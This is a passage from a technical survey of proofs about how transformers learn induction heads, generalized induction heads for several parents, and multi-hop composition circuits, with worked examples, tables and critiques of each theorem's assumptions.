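With the repeating chain alone, the largest entry is at the position itself, so the first layer would learn to attend to the wrong place. The mix fixes this because the positive and negative entries cancel. Pooling all the sequences in the mix fails because neighbouring tokens then match exactly half the time and look independent, even though the parent's entry is still 0.64.

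In the mix, only odd lags have positive entries, which fits the temporary preference for odd lags that Edelman and colleagues found in real transformers. The two-state tables in their study also have eigenvalues spread evenly around zero.

The proof guarantees much less than what happens in this example. Here $\gamma$ can be almost 0.2, so the proof guarantees the parent a lead of about 0.002, while the actual lead is 0.23.

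### Stage two and the theorem

After stage one, each position with a parent holds a nearly exact copy of the parent's token. Stage two must train the second layer to attend to positions whose copy matches the last token. Since the prior treats all tokens alike, the gradient raises all matching scores equally and lowers all the others equally. The matrix $A^{(2)}$ therefore reduces to one number, the matching strength $\beta$, which has the same role as $\beta$ in the worked example of an induction head.

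Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient on $\beta$ is close to another mutual information, one that depends on $\beta$. This mutual information is positive, so $\beta$ grows. Their lower bound on the growth rate shrinks like $e^{-2\beta}$, while their bound on the error from a finite context grows roughly like $e^{\beta}/T_{\text{eff}}^{1/4}$, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective length of the sequence. The proof stops when the two bounds are equal, which happens when $e^{\beta}$ is of order $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. At that point $\beta$ is of order $\log T_{\text{eff}}$.

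Effective length is a rough count of the independent pieces of evidence in a sequence. To find it, split the graph into its separate trees and count the leaves of each, meaning the positions without children. Then

$$T_{\text{eff}}=\frac{T}{\text{largest number of leaves in any tree}} .$$

A Markov chain has one leaf, so its effective length is $T$. A list of separate input-output pairs also has effective length $T$. If every position had position 1 as its parent, $T_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 1. The context would then contain only transitions from one token, so no method could estimate the other rows of the table. A balanced binary tree has an effective length of about 2, because half its positions are leaves. The theorem does not apply to it, although the task may well be learnable because the context contains many different transitions.

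Theorem 1 states that if $T_{\text{eff}}$ is larger than some polynomial in $S$ and $1/\gamma$, there are step sizes and stage lengths for which the trained model satisfies

$$L(\hat\theta)-L^*\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}},\qquad a_{i,p(i)}\ge 1-O\!\left(\tfrac1T\right)\ \text{for every } i \text{ with a parent}.$$

$L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows the table, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\lesssim$ hides factors that depend on $S$ and $\gamma$. The model therefore recovers the graph, and its loss approaches the best possible value as the effective length grows. For a Markov chain, the model learns an induction head. A companion theorem covers tables unlike those in training.

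The rate is extremely slow, with a proven exponent of $\gamma/24$, or about 1/120 in the two-token example. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound would take a sequence $2^{120}$ times as long. The matching strength is also modest. With an effective length of 1,000 and all constants set to one, a match would get only about 1.8 times the attention of a non-match. Trained models do far better, since Nichani and colleagues find the expected weights with just 20 positions. The bound shows that the loss converges, but it is not a useful estimate of the context length a real model needs.

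Part of the slowness comes from the roots. They hold an average of earlier tokens, so they partly match every query and receive some attention that should go elsewhere. The proof allows for many roots, but a Markov chain has only two, so the general exponent overstates the slowness in that case.

### What the assumptions buy

| Assumption | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Population gradients | No sampling noise, so the parent's lead is reliable and $A^{(2)}$ stays symmetric |
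| One layer frozen at a time | The values $g_{ij}$ stay put in stage one, and stage two starts from a finished first layer |
| $\beta_0$ of order $T_{\text{eff}}^{-3/2}$ or less | The second layer's softmax is close to linear, which gives the simple gradient formula |
| Fixed sparsity | Two matrices to follow instead of three much larger ones |
| At most one parent per position | Every path to a token from an earlier one runs through its parent |
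| Every transition probability above $\gamma/S$ | Token frequencies settle in long sequences, and the parent's lead is strict |
| Rows of the table differ from $\mu$ by a minimum amount | A parent carries some information about its child |
| Prior unchanged by renaming tokens | $A^{(2)}$ reduces to a single number |
| Uniform average table | The entry for attending to oneself is zero |
| Uniform last token | Training tests every row of the table equally |
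| At least a share $\gamma$ of positions have parents | The context contains enough transitions to estimate the table |
| Large effective length | Averages over one context are close to their expected values |

Some of these assumptions are mild. Nichani and colleagues sketch a version for finite data that needs on the order of $T_{\text{eff}}\log T$ training sequences. Sampling noise would break the symmetry of $A^{(2)}$, so this version replaces stage two with one large step on fresh data. The conditions on the tables are also close to what experimenters use. If each row is an independent Dirichlet draw, a table meets them with probability 0.99 for a suitable constant $\gamma$. But the conditions exclude deterministic tables, and therefore the noiseless input-output task, in which each input has exactly one possible output.

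The data processing argument relies on the last token being drawn uniformly. If it came from the chain, common tokens would be the query more often, and their rows would have more weight in the gradient. The entry at the parent would then be a weighted version of the mutual information, and the argument would not apply directly.

Freezing the second layer at a tiny $\beta_0$ makes the gradient formula accurate but learning slow. The number of steps times the step size has to be of order $T^2\log T/\beta_0$, which for a Markov chain is at least $T^{3.5}\log T$. Ordinary training doesn't freeze the second layer, so its matching strength would grow during training, and the first layer's gradient would grow with it.

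The theorem's largest simplification is its starting point. The reduced model starts with two of the three parts that Singh and colleagues had to isolate to get smooth learning, though one is still weak. Copying works perfectly because the output weights are fixed, and matching is faint but already points in the right direction. Only the previous-token head, or its equivalent in another graph, has to be learned from scratch. The theorem therefore explains very well how the first layer learns the graph, but explains much less about how a model reaches this starting point.

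### Three gradient steps in the opposite regime

An earlier argument by Bietti and colleagues addresses part of that gap for their task with trigger characters. For the theory, they use a single trigger, make every distribution uniform over a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, and count the loss only at the trigger's second occurrence. The correct answer is then the token that followed it the first time.

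They freeze the embeddings and most other weights at random values and train three matrices: the second layer's output matrix and the key matrix of each layer. Their analysis treats each of these as an associative memory,

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top ,$$

where the $u_i$ and $v_j$ are vectors that stand for tokens or positions. Long random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so $v_j^\top W u_i$ is close to $\alpha_{ij}$, and the matrix works like a lookup table from $i$ to $j$. Gradient steps add terms of this form, which leaves the question of which associations become strong. Their argument takes one step on each matrix, starting at the output.

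1. The output matrix learns to copy. Attention is still uniform, so the second layer passes on an average of the whole context. The right answer is always somewhere in that average, while other tokens are there only by chance. Over many sequences, the gradient links each token to itself in the output. Predictions remain close to random, because the answer is still one token among many.
2. The second layer's key matrix learns to match. Now that copying works, attending to the answer's position would lower the loss. The first layer's average at that position includes the trigger just before it, so the step associates the trigger with its own copy.
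3. The first layer's key matrix learns to look one step back. Until then, every position after the trigger has some of the trigger in its average, and the second head attends to all of them. Moving the first layer's attention to the previous position makes the trigger stand out at the answer's position.

The second step needs a large vocabulary and a fairly short context. For context length $T$ and vocabulary size $N$, the useful part of the gradient is of order $1/T$ and the bound on the rest is of order $T/N$, so this bound only guarantees success if $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. A large vocabulary helps because few tokens repeat by chance. Nichani and colleagues instead assume that $T$ is much larger than the vocabulary size, which they call $S$, because they need each token to occur often enough for its frequency to stabilize.

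Neither condition seems necessary in practice. Bietti and colleagues run their experiments with 65 characters and sequences of length 256, far outside the regime of their own argument, and the induction head still forms. They also describe their $T/N$ bound as crude and expect a finer analysis to improve it.

The same experiments support the order of the steps. In some runs, Bietti and colleagues froze selected matrices for the first 300 iterations. The key matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the correct associations even while both key matrices stayed at their random starting values. The second layer's key matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's was with the second's frozen. Training the two together seemed to help both.

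The two proofs fit together as one sequence: copying, weak matching, attention to the parent, and then strong matching. Bietti and colleagues train the first layer last, while Nichani and colleagues train it first. But Nichani and colleagues start from a model that already copies and weakly prefers matches, which is roughly what the first two steps of Bietti and colleagues produce. Edelman and colleagues' two-step analysis, where the second layer's matching scores give the first layer its useful gradient, fits the middle of the sequence. Bietti and colleagues' three-step argument is the weaker of the two proofs, because it is partly heuristic and ends with the right associations but no bound on the final loss. Both proofs fix the training order in advance.

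## Proofs for tokens with several parents and layers with several heads

Nichani and colleagues need only one head in the first layer because each token has at most one parent. If a token depends on two earlier tokens, the first layer has to bring both to the same position. The obvious way is to give each parent its own head, but gradient descent then has to make the heads attend to different parents.

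### Why identical heads stay identical

Suppose two heads start with the same weights and the later layers treat their outputs alike. Swapping the heads leaves the loss unchanged, so

$$L(\theta_1,\theta_2)=L(\theta_2,\theta_1)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_2}\ \text{ whenever }\theta_1=\theta_2 .$$

Both heads get the same update at every step and never separate, however long training lasts.

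In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) show this in a single attention layer. In their task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, each with a different influence. They drew the initial attention weights at random between $-u$ and $u$. Training was slower for smaller $u$, and at $u=0$ the model learned only one of the three patterns.

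Random initial weights normally provide a small perturbation that breaks the tie, but a proof must then establish which head learns which parent. The main proofs for several parents avoid this problem by fixing the assignment in advance, either in the initial weights or in the training objective.

### A copier, a selector and a matcher

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) encode the assignment in the initial weights. They study Markov chains in which each token has $n$ parents at fixed distances before it, again with a new transition table for every sequence. Their model has three trainable parts.

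The first attention layer copies earlier tokens. It has $M$ heads, and each head attends to the $M$ previous positions using one score for each distance, so its attention doesn't depend on what the tokens are. A head with one dominant score copies the token at that distance.

The feed-forward layer selects. It has one weight $c_S$ for every set $S$ of at most $D$ heads, and it determines how similar position $l$ looks to position $L+1$, whose token the model has to predict:

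$$s_l=\sum_S p_S\prod_{h\in S}\big\langle v^{(h)}_l,\,v^{(h)}_{L+1}\big\rangle,\qquad p_S=\frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'}c_{S'}^2}.$$

Here $v^{(h)}_l$ is the output of head $h$ at position $l$. If the heads copy perfectly, the product is 1 when the two positions have the same tokens at every distance in $S$, and 0 otherwise.

The second attention layer does the matching. It multiplies $s_l$ by a single number $a$, which plays the same role as $\beta$ in the worked induction head, and averages the tokens using the resulting attention weights. With three heads and sets of at most two, the model has 17 trainable parameters: nine position scores, seven set weights (one for the empty set) and $a$.

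If one set $S^*$ takes all the weight and $a$ is large, the model becomes what Chen and colleagues call a generalized induction head. It finds earlier positions whose preceding tokens match the current ones at the distances in $S^*$, and predicts the average of the tokens at those positions. If nothing matches, it predicts token frequencies. When $S^*$ contains only the previous position, the model is an ordinary induction head.

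### The modified chi-squared criterion

The choice of $S^*$ comes from the gradient on the set weights. As in the one-parent proof, the second layer starts out attending almost uniformly, so raising $p_S$ slightly favours positions that match on $S$. This lowers the loss if those positions hold the right token more often than chance. In a long context, a typical earlier position and the position to predict behave like independent draws from the chain's stationary distribution $\mu$. The benefit is then proportional to

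$$\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)=\mathbb E\Big[\mu(Z_S)\Big(\sum_e\frac{\mu(e\mid Z_S)^2}{\mu(e)}-1\Big)\Big],$$

where $Z_S$ stands for the tokens at the distances in $S$, and the average runs over tables and over $Z_S$. Without the factor $\mu(Z_S)$, this would be the chi-squared mutual information between the next token and $Z_S$. The extra factor is the probability that an independent position has the same tokens. It falls as $S$ grows, because longer patterns recur less often. A set that rarely matches produces little gradient, however informative each match would be.

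If there are $d$ token types and all combinations of tokens in $S$ are equally likely, the criterion is the mutual information divided by $d^{|S|}$. Adding a parent to $S$ therefore raises the criterion only if it multiplies the mutual information by more than $d$. Adding a non-parent to the full set of parents adds no information, so it never raises the criterion.

A small example shows how this can go right or wrong. Let the tokens be $+1$ and $-1$, let $x_1$ be the previous token and $x_2$ the one before it, and let the next token be $+1$ with probability

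$$\tfrac12\,(1+\alpha x_2+\gamma x_1x_2),\qquad |\alpha|+|\gamma|<1 .$$

$\alpha$ measures the influence of $x_2$ alone, and $\gamma$ measures the influence of whether the two parents agree. $x_1$ alone carries no information about the next token. The mutual information with the next token is $\alpha^2$ for $x_2$ and $\alpha^2+\gamma^2$ for both parents. The token three back is not a parent, but it influences $x_1$, so its mutual information is $\gamma^4$. The criterion is the mutual information divided by 2 for a single token and by 4 for the pair. The table assumes a window of three positions and sets of at most two.

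| Influences | Two back only | Both parents | Three back only | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.2,\ \gamma=0.6$ | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.065 | Both parents |
| $\alpha=0.6,\ \gamma=0.2$ | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.001 | Two back only |
| $\alpha=0.1,\ \gamma=0.8$ | 0.005 | 0.163 | 0.205 | Three back only |

In the second row, the model drops a true parent. In the third, it drops both parents and picks a token that isn't one. That token is so informative because the chain nearly repeats. At $\gamma=1$, each token would be the product of the two before it, so the sequence would have period three.

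Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model can select only some of the parents, or informative tokens that are not parents. They present the penalty as a reasonable compromise, since large sets match too rarely in a short context to give reliable estimates. However, the criterion does not depend on context length, so in the second row the model would leave out the previous token even with enough context to estimate the full table. For chains with a uniform stationary distribution, they identify two cases in which the selected set is exactly the parent set. In the first, each token has a single parent, which recovers the result of Nichani and colleagues. In the second, the feed-forward layer is restricted to sets of the correct size.

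### Three stages and a head start

The convergence proof trains one part at a time by gradient flow.

1. **Set weights.** The ratio of the best set's weight to any other grows according to
$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{c_{S^*}^2}{c_S^2}\approx\frac{4a}{C}\big(\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)-\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)\big),$$
where $C$, the sum of all the squared weights, stays constant. The best set therefore takes over exponentially fast.
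2. **Position scores.** Each head in $S^*$ concentrates on its own distance, and the bound on the remaining error falls roughly as one over the training time. The other heads barely change, because the prediction hardly depends on them any more.
3. **Matching strength.** The number $a$ grows very quickly up to a certain value and then only logarithmically, until it reaches $(\log L)/8$. A match then gets $L^{1/8}$ times the attention of a non-match, which is only 1.8 times for a context of 100 tokens.

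At the end of training, the model differs from an ideal generalized induction head by at most order $L^{-1/8}$, where $L$ is the context length, so halving the bound requires a context 256 times as long.

Chen and colleagues expect the same stages to appear when all parts train together, because the three rates are so different. Their simulation supports this only in part. It used three token types, and each token's parents were the tokens one and two positions back. In joint training, the set containing the tokens two and three positions back dominated at first. The set of true parents then overtook it, and the loss fell sharply. But the true parents ended with only about 0.6 of the weight, while two other sets kept about 0.2 each. When the parts were trained in stages, the true parents took nearly all the weight.

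The more serious limitation is the starting point. In the proof, each head $h$ already favours distance $h$, and its score for that distance must exceed its other scores by at least

$$\Delta w=\log(M-1)-\log\Big(\Big[1+\frac{\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}}{14\,\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)}\Big]^{1/2H}-1\Big),$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}$ is the lead of the best set over the runner-up. Chen and colleagues describe this as "slightly breaking the symmetry". In the first row of the table, though, the required gap is 6.2, which means that each of the three heads must put 99.6% of its attention on its assigned position before training begins. Even if every competing set had a value of zero, the figure would be 98.9%.

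The simulations worked with less initial attention on the assigned position than the theorem requires, about 91% in the staged run and 57% in the joint run, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. In every case, however, the initial weights already determined which head would copy which position, and training only sharpened that assignment.

### Giving each head its own target

Cheng and colleagues start all heads at zero and break the symmetry between them in the training objective instead. They study directed acyclic graphs, which have directed edges and no loops. Every position except the roots has $K$ parents, and the distances to them can vary. Their single attention layer has $K$ heads that attend by position.

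If the objective rewards every head for attending to the position with the highest mutual information, all heads attend to the same parent, which Cheng and colleagues call head collapse. On a ten-node graph with two parents per non-root node, both heads learned identical patterns and missed the other parent.

Their remedy, kernel-guided mutual information, gives each head a different measure. Let $\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that a child has value $s'$ when its $\ell$-th parent has value $s$, averaged over the other parents. For positions $i$ and $j$, the version based on KL divergence is

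$$\tilde I^{\,\ell}(i,j)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}P(s_j=s)\,\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)\,\log\frac{P(s_i=s',\,s_j=s)}{P(s_i=s')\,P(s_j=s)}\Big].$$

Training maximizes the sum of these values over all heads and pairs of positions, each weighted by the head's attention. An expected log-probability is highest when the distribution inside the logarithm matches the one the expectation is taken over. The two match when $j$ is the $\ell$-th parent, so head $\ell$ learns to attend to that parent.

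Cheng and colleagues prove that for sequences of length $T$, the number of steps this takes is of order $T^2\log T$ divided by the gap between the best and second-best positions. Their experiments show the same scaling. The proof that each head finds its own parent covers only the KL version. For other measures, including chi-squared, they prove that each head finds the position with the highest value, and in their chi-squared experiment these positions were the true parents.

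The objective requires accurate estimates of every $\tilde I^{\,\ell}(i,j)$, which the proof assumes are available. Each parent's influence therefore has to be separated out before the heads start learning, and ordinary training with next-token loss doesn't give the heads this information. The parents must also influence the child in different ways. The experiments use one fixed transition table at a time, so the model doesn't have to infer a new table from each context.

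Looking at parents one at a time can also miss a parent that matters only in combination with another, like $x_1$ in the example above, because such a parent has zero mutual information with its child. An unrelated token also has zero, and a tie between the two removes the gap in the theorem. The criterion of Chen and colleagues evaluates sets of tokens together and can detect such a parent, as the first row of the table shows.

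### Fitting several parents into one head

A model can also avoid dividing the work among several heads in a layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can represent a conditional $k$-gram, a predictor that matches on the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$. Earlier constructions needed either two layers with $k$ heads in the first, or three layers with one head each.

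The idea is to pack the whole context into one weighted average. For $k=2$, the first head gives the previous token a quarter of its attention and the token before that three quarters:

$$v_n=\tfrac14x_{n-1}+\tfrac34x_{n-2}.$$

The unequal weights preserve the order of the tokens. For larger $k$, they are proportional to $3,9,\dots,3^k$. The final position needs a code for the last two tokens including the current one, $u_n=\tfrac14x_n+\tfrac34x_{n-1}$. In earlier constructions, a second head supplied this code. Here the feed-forward layer isolates $x_{n-2}$, which has the largest weight in $v_n$, and computes

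$$u_n=\tfrac14x_n+3v_n-\tfrac94x_{n-2}.$$

The second head compares $u$ at the final position with $v$ at every earlier one. Their cosine similarity is 1 only if both tokens match. If the two tokens are distinct and one is replaced by a third, the similarity is 0.9 when the older token still matches and 0.1 when the more recent one does. The head therefore needs a large matching strength to distinguish a full match from a match on the older token. The precision of the weights also has to grow in proportion to $k$.

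In an experiment on third-order chains, the first layer of a trained model gave increasing attention to the tokens one, two and three back, and almost none to anything earlier. This agrees with the construction, but the convergence theorem covers only $k=1$, where $u_n$ is just the current token and the model doesn't need to pack several tokens together. The proof assumes that the position scores are trained first and then the matching strength, with everything else fixed at its best value. It closely follows the argument of Nichani and colleagues.

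The theorem therefore does not show that gradient descent can learn the feed-forward computation, which makes higher orders possible with one head. A partial extension to higher orders again uses two heads in the first layer, with one fixed at its optimum and the other trained. It also assumes reversible chains, whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards. *What One Cannot, Two Can* describes the general analysis as intractable without strong assumptions.

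### Between exact matches and token counts

An ideal generalized induction head and an exact $k$-gram predictor both require very large matching strengths. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) works out what the circuit computes at moderate strengths. Their construction has $k$ copying heads and one matching head. In the simplest case, an earlier position gets attention proportional to $e^{\beta m}$, where $m$ is the number of its $k$ preceding tokens that match the current context.

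Consider A B A C A B A again, now with $k=2$. The last two tokens, B A, occurred once before, and C followed them. An exact-match predictor would therefore give C probability 1 on the strength of a single observation. Five positions have two tokens before them: C matches on both tokens, B on one, and the three As on neither. The softer circuit gives

$$P(C)=\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+e^{\beta}+3},\qquad P(B)=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+e^{\beta}+3},\qquad P(A)=\frac{3}{e^{2\beta}+e^{\beta}+3}.$$

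At $\beta=2$, these are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05. At $\beta=0$, they are the token frequencies over the five positions. The circuit thus mixes estimates from longer and shorter contexts and relies more on the shorter ones when full matches are rare. D'Angelo and colleagues compare this to Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes n-gram predictors using fixed weights.

A special token at the beginning of the sequence allows another kind of smoothing. If the matching head always gives this token some attention, the effect is like adding a constant to every count. Adding 1 is best when all tables are equally likely, as in the in-context Markov chain task. Other constants suit rows drawn independently from other Dirichlet distributions.

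D'Angelo and colleagues then trained transformers on second-order chains with five token types. Models without the special token spread their attention over partial matches, while models with it learned to add constants to the counts when the rows were independent. In another task, where contexts with the same most recent token had similar rows, the models used partial matches even with the special token available, and did better than adding any of the fixed constants tested. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained models, which included a standard transformer with feed-forward layers.

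On that task, the trained models gave more weight to a match on the recent token than on the older one. The single-head construction does the opposite, so it would smooth poorly there at moderate matching strength. D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that training reaches their circuit or determine which matching strengths minimize the loss. Their results suggest another explanation for why the wrong sets kept about 0.4 of the weight in the joint training run by Chen and colleagues. With only 100 tokens of context, a mixture of sets may predict better than any single set.

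### Dividing the work without a head start

No proof discussed so far shows how a two-layer transformer, trained on next-token loss from small random weights, divides several parents among its heads. The closest results concern a single attention layer. Yüksel and colleagues analyse a simplified regression task with nearly identical heads, which first compete for the same pattern before one diverges from the others. Their task uses the same rule for every sequence, so the layer can store the rule in its weights and no later head has to read the copies. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also treats the problem as symmetry breaking under stochastic gradient descent, and describes the process exactly for very high-dimensional inputs. Its model also has a single attention layer, which makes the prediction directly.

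A composed circuit adds a difficulty, which is easy to see in the model of Chen and colleagues. If all the heads start with the same attention, they all write the same vector, so every set of a given size has the same product in $s_l$. The feed-forward layer's gradient then doesn't favor any of those sets over the others. And unless that layer weights some heads more than others, identical heads get identical gradients. Neither the attention layer nor the feed-forward layer can break the tie until the other does, so the outcome may depend on small random differences in both.

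## Proofs about depth and multi-hop lookup

Every circuit described so far fits in two layers, even for high-order Markov chains, because a longer context changes what the second head matches but doesn't add another search. In k-hop lookup, each search starts from the result of the previous one. A transformer can in principle do this with far fewer than one layer per hop, but it is harder to train one to do so, and trained models often use more layers than they need.

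### One layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can do one-hop lookup (returning what followed the latest match) on every input only if

$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n,$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the number of values per position, $p$ the bits of precision, $n$ the input length and $c$ a constant. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay constant while $p$ grows like $\log n$.

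The proof turns the transformer into a message between two people. Alice has a list of bits, say 1, 0, 1, 1, and Bob has the number of one of them, say 3. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he must name his bit. She doesn't know which bit he wants, so her message must be at least as long as her list. Now they build a sequence together. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end:

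$$0\;\mathbf 1\;0\;\mathbf 0\;?\;\mathbf 1\;0\;\mathbf 1\;?$$

One-hop lookup at the last position returns the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer model, that position takes a weighted average of the inputs, and the contribution of Alice's tokens doesn't depend on Bob's, so Alice can compute her part of the average and send it using about $m$ numbers per head. If the model were too small, this message would be shorter than her list, which is impossible. The argument fails with two layers because the first layer can mix Bob's question mark into the next position before the second layer takes its average.

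The theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it only matters for very long inputs. A single layer with 12 heads and 768 values per position, the size of a layer in the smallest GPT-2 model, has $hmp$ of about 147,000 at 16-bit precision. GPT-2's context is 1,024 tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that size and can't by itself explain why one-layer models fail in ordinary training runs.

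### Doubling the distance at each layer

For $k$ hops, Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer with $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers. A thousand hops take 11 layers.

The idea is to double the number of hops at each layer. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop leads from the last letter, at position 12, to position 7, and another leads from position 7 to position 5. Once every position stores its one-hop pointer, a single layer can compute two hops for all of them. Position 12 attends to position 7 and copies the pointer stored there, which is 5. The next layer does the same with two-hop pointers to reach four hops, and the layer after that reaches eight.

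This works because attention updates all positions in parallel. Sanford and colleagues formalize this with Massively Parallel Computation, a model in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with $R+1$ layers can reproduce an $R$-round protocol, and a protocol can reproduce an $L$-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. Recurrent networks process tokens one after another, so they need either about $k$ layers or a very wide state.

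The matching lower bound, that transformers of moderate size need on the order of $\log k$ layers, depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. Under this conjecture, machines with small memories need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. A much shallower transformer for k-hop lookup would give a protocol that beats this limit. The construction doesn't depend on the conjecture.

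### Composing visible and hidden permutations

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can find a doubling circuit for a related task, k-fold composition.

A permutation rearranges $N$ items without sending two of them to the same place. The input contains $k$ permutations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, drawn afresh for each example, and a starting item $x$. Another $k$ permutations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ stay fixed throughout training and never appear in the input. The model has to compute

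$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x).$$

The task therefore mixes facts from the context with facts that the model must store in its weights. Wang and colleagues compare it to reading a text that says John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the reader also needs to know that a quarterback plays football.

Applying $\pi_i$ and then $\sigma_i$ counts as one hop. The input has $kN$ positions, and position $(i,j)$ holds the value $\sigma_i(j)$ along with its own coordinates. There is no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other.

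Suppose $k=4$, $N=5$ and the starting item is 2. Let the permutations take it along this path:

$$2\xrightarrow{\pi_1}5\xrightarrow{\sigma_1}3\xrightarrow{\pi_2}1\xrightarrow{\sigma_2}4\xrightarrow{\pi_3}2\xrightarrow{\sigma_3}1\xrightarrow{\pi_4}3\xrightarrow{\sigma_4}5 .$$

After one, two, three and four hops, the item is 3, 4, 1 and 5. Three layers are enough to find the answer:

| Layer | Position (1,2), where the answer will appear | Position (3,4), which prepares the second half |
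|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attends to (1,5), copies 3: one hop | Attends to (3,2), copies 1: one hop |
| 2 | Attends to (2,3), copies 4: two hops | Attends to (4,1), copies 5: two hops |
| 3 | Attends to (3,4), copies 5: four hops | Not needed |

The position that gives the answer never holds the three-hop item, 1. Position (3,4) passes through that item while computing the last two hops.

When $k$ is a power of two, the construction needs $\log_2 k+1$ layers and $kN(3+\log_2 k)$ values per position. Only the first layer depends on the hidden permutations. Each later layer follows a fixed rule and attends to the current item one, two, four or more blocks further on. Later layers use earlier results in their queries and values, so the circuit, unlike the induction head, relies on Q- and V-composition.

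### Why hard examples alone are not enough

Wang and colleagues prove that training only on k-fold examples is very hard for any statistical-query learner, which learns only from approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent broadly fits this description because a gradient is an average. Such a learner needs either $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or averages accurate to $N^{-\Omega(k)}$, which by the usual estimate means that either its running time or its number of examples grows exponentially with $k$. If computing time is ignored, about $kN\log N$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. Learning is hard because a partly correct solution hardly improves the final answer, so the averages give the learner almost no information about which guesses to improve. If its guess for $\pi_i$ is right on $F_i$ of the $N$ items, its accuracy exceeds chance by exactly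 $(1-\tfrac1N)\prod_i\frac{F_i-1}{N-1}$. With $N=5$ and three items right in every permutation, accuracy is 60% for one hop but only 20.001% for 16 hops, where chance is 20%.

### A curriculum that trains one layer at a time

Wang and colleagues analyse a curriculum in which easier examples supply the missing signal. The model trains on one-hop examples, then on two hops, four hops and so on up to $k$. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention scores and one on the readout, the matrix that turns a layer's output into a prediction.

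The theorem requires on the order of $k^4N^6$ examples per stage, up to logarithmic factors. With a suitably large step size, the trained model then has a high probability of predicting nearly perfectly on every possible input. For $k=16$ and $N=5$, the formula gives about a billion examples, ignoring constants. This is far from efficient, but the requirement grows polynomially with $k$ rather than exponentially.

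The first gradient step shows how the model discovers permutations it never sees. At the start, attention is uniform and the model gives all $N$ answers equal probability. Suppose the query is $(i,j)$ and the correct answer is $s=\sigma_i(\pi_i(j))$. Attending to any position that holds $s$ would improve the prediction, and every block has exactly one such position. In block $i$, it is always $(i,\pi_i(j))$. In the other blocks, its place changes at random from one example to the next, so those contributions average out. The population gradient therefore changes the score of position $(p,q)$ in the direction

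$$\frac{\beta_0}{k^2N^2}\Big(\mathbf 1[p=i,\;q=\pi_i(j)]-\frac1N\,\mathbf 1[p=i]\Big),$$

where $\beta_0$ is the initial strength of the readout. One large step writes all the hidden permutations into the first layer. As in the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the right position wins because its relation to the answer is the same in every sequence.

The same argument applies to later stages, where the hops are longer. The layer below has already computed its hops at every position, so one position reliably holds the correct answer and the others hold it only by chance. Each stage adds a small error, and the proof still holds because the total grows only in proportion to depth.

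### The data mix creates its own curriculum

Designing stages by hand is often impractical, so Wang and colleagues also study training on all hop counts at once. They prove that the same number of examples is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that the layers still learn one after another.

An untrained layer attends uniformly and writes the same average at every position. The layer above copies from that output, so it would copy the same thing wherever it attended. Changing its attention can't change its prediction, and its population gradient is therefore zero. At the first step, only layer 1 has a nonzero gradient. Once layer 1 computes one hop, layer 2 gets a gradient from the two-hop examples, and the higher layers follow in order.

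The induction head forms in the reverse order, starting with the second layer. The orders differ because the one-hop examples here train the first layer directly. The order in which a composed circuit's layers form therefore depends partly on which intermediate results are labeled in the training data.

Two simplifications in the proof make this easier than it would be in an ordinary transformer. Every layer has its own readout, and the loss for $2^{\ell-1}$ hops uses only the output of layer $\ell$, so each layer's task is set in advance. The value matrices also stay fixed at the copying operation that the construction needs, so gradient descent doesn't have to discover it, although these matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations. Wang and colleagues show that if the value matrices started at zero, their population gradient would be zero, so learning them would require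 different initial weights or different data.

Their first experiments follow the theory closely. A five-layer model trained with the curriculum learned 16-fold composition with $N=5$, and the loss for each hop count fell to zero after that hop count's training stage. A four-layer model learned 8-fold composition from mixed data. Both models used the architecture and initial weights of the theorems, so these results mainly confirm that the predicted behaviour appears at small sizes.

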